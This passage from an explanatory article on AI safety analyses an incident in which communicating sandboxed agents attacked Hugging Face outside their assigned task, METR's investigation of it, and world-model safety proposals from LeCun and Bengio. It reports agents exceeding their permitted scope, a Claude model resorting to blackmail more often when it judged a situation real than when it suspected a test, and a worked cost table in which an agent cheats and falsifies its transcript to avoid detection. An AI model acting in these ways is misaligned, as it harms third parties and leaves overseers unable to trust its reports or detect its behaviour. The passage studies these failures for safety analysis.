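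The failures were therefore closely connected. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery gave hundreds of others a way to do harm. By contrast, if 700 robots each had a separate 1% chance of causing an accident, we would expect about seven accidents. A fair comparison with objective-driven agents would have to test groups as well as individuals.

A safety test would also have to keep the agents from recognising it as a test. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the situation was real, but in 6.5% when it thought it was being tested. An agent with a better world model might be better at telling tests from real situations.

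METR's investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though some of the attackers were copies of that model. One LessWrong reader argued that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent, and another called its scope far too narrow.

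Still, the investigators could read the agents' reasoning in words, and they learned a good deal from it about why the agents had joined the attack. If the agents had been JEPA planners, the investigators would have had to start with lists of numbers.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

LeCun says that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes were badly designed. He also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. METR's account supports him on the sandboxes. The agents posted to the main message board by creating folders in the package store, which required only the permissions for installing software. The store wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

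His description of the agents' behaviour is only partly right. They were trying to pass, as OpenAI had asked. But OpenAI had also told them to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face knowing this was outside their task.

This is awkward for LeCun's argument, because the agent he proposes would be even more devoted to its objective. Suppose an agent's task is impossible, and failing costs 10. Cheating takes effort worth 1 and carries a penalty of 50 if the scorer notices:

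| Plan | Chance that the scorer notices | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | – | 10 |
| Cheat openly | 50% | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| Cheat and falsify the transcript, for 2 more units of effort | 10% | 3 + 5 = 8 |

An agent that minimises this cost will falsify the transcript without wanting to deceive people, just as the robot took the key to the charging room without wanting power over them.

LeCun could reply that a proper guardrail would penalise the cheating itself, whether or not anyone noticed. The third plan's cost would then be 53, and the agent would give up. This is an advantage of his design, provided that the guardrail can recognise cheating in the predicted states. In July, the agents came up with methods that their supervisors hadn't listed, so a guardrail would have had to recognise that replacing the target program was cheating, even without having seen an example.

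*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as saying of AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." Hinton fears that they may develop harmful subgoals while pursuing that goal. LeCun's explanation of the break-in is close to this. The two men disagree mainly about whether engineers can build limits that will hold.

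### Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has helped develop two other proposals that base safety on a world model. Both require more of the model than LeCun's program does.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others set out the first in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It combines a world model with a mathematical definition of acceptable results and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, or at least a strict limit on the probability of harm, before people rely on the system. For a robot carrying a cup, the proof has to cover every outcome possible under the model, including those where the table is slippery, even if the best plan has a low predicted cost.

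LeCun's program doesn't require such a proof, and today's JEPA planners couldn't supply one because they usually predict a single future and have no proven limit on their errors. Even a valid proof applies only to the world the model describes, so the cup can still fall if the model leaves out the possibility of a wet table.

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could use it to check another agent's plans and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

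Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three theories of how a new chemical behaves. Under the first two, a planned experiment is harmless, but under the third it has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The overall risk is 5%, so a system with a 1% risk limit would block the experiment. A planner that relied only on the most likely theory would predict no harm.

This requires reliable probabilities, whereas LeCun recommends replacing probabilistic models with energy-based ones. Scientist AI also separates prediction from action, so the system that judges a plan has no incentive to approve it. In LeCun's design, the same agent predicts the results, scores them and acts. But Scientist AI would still miss the explosion if none of its theories allowed for one, and people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.
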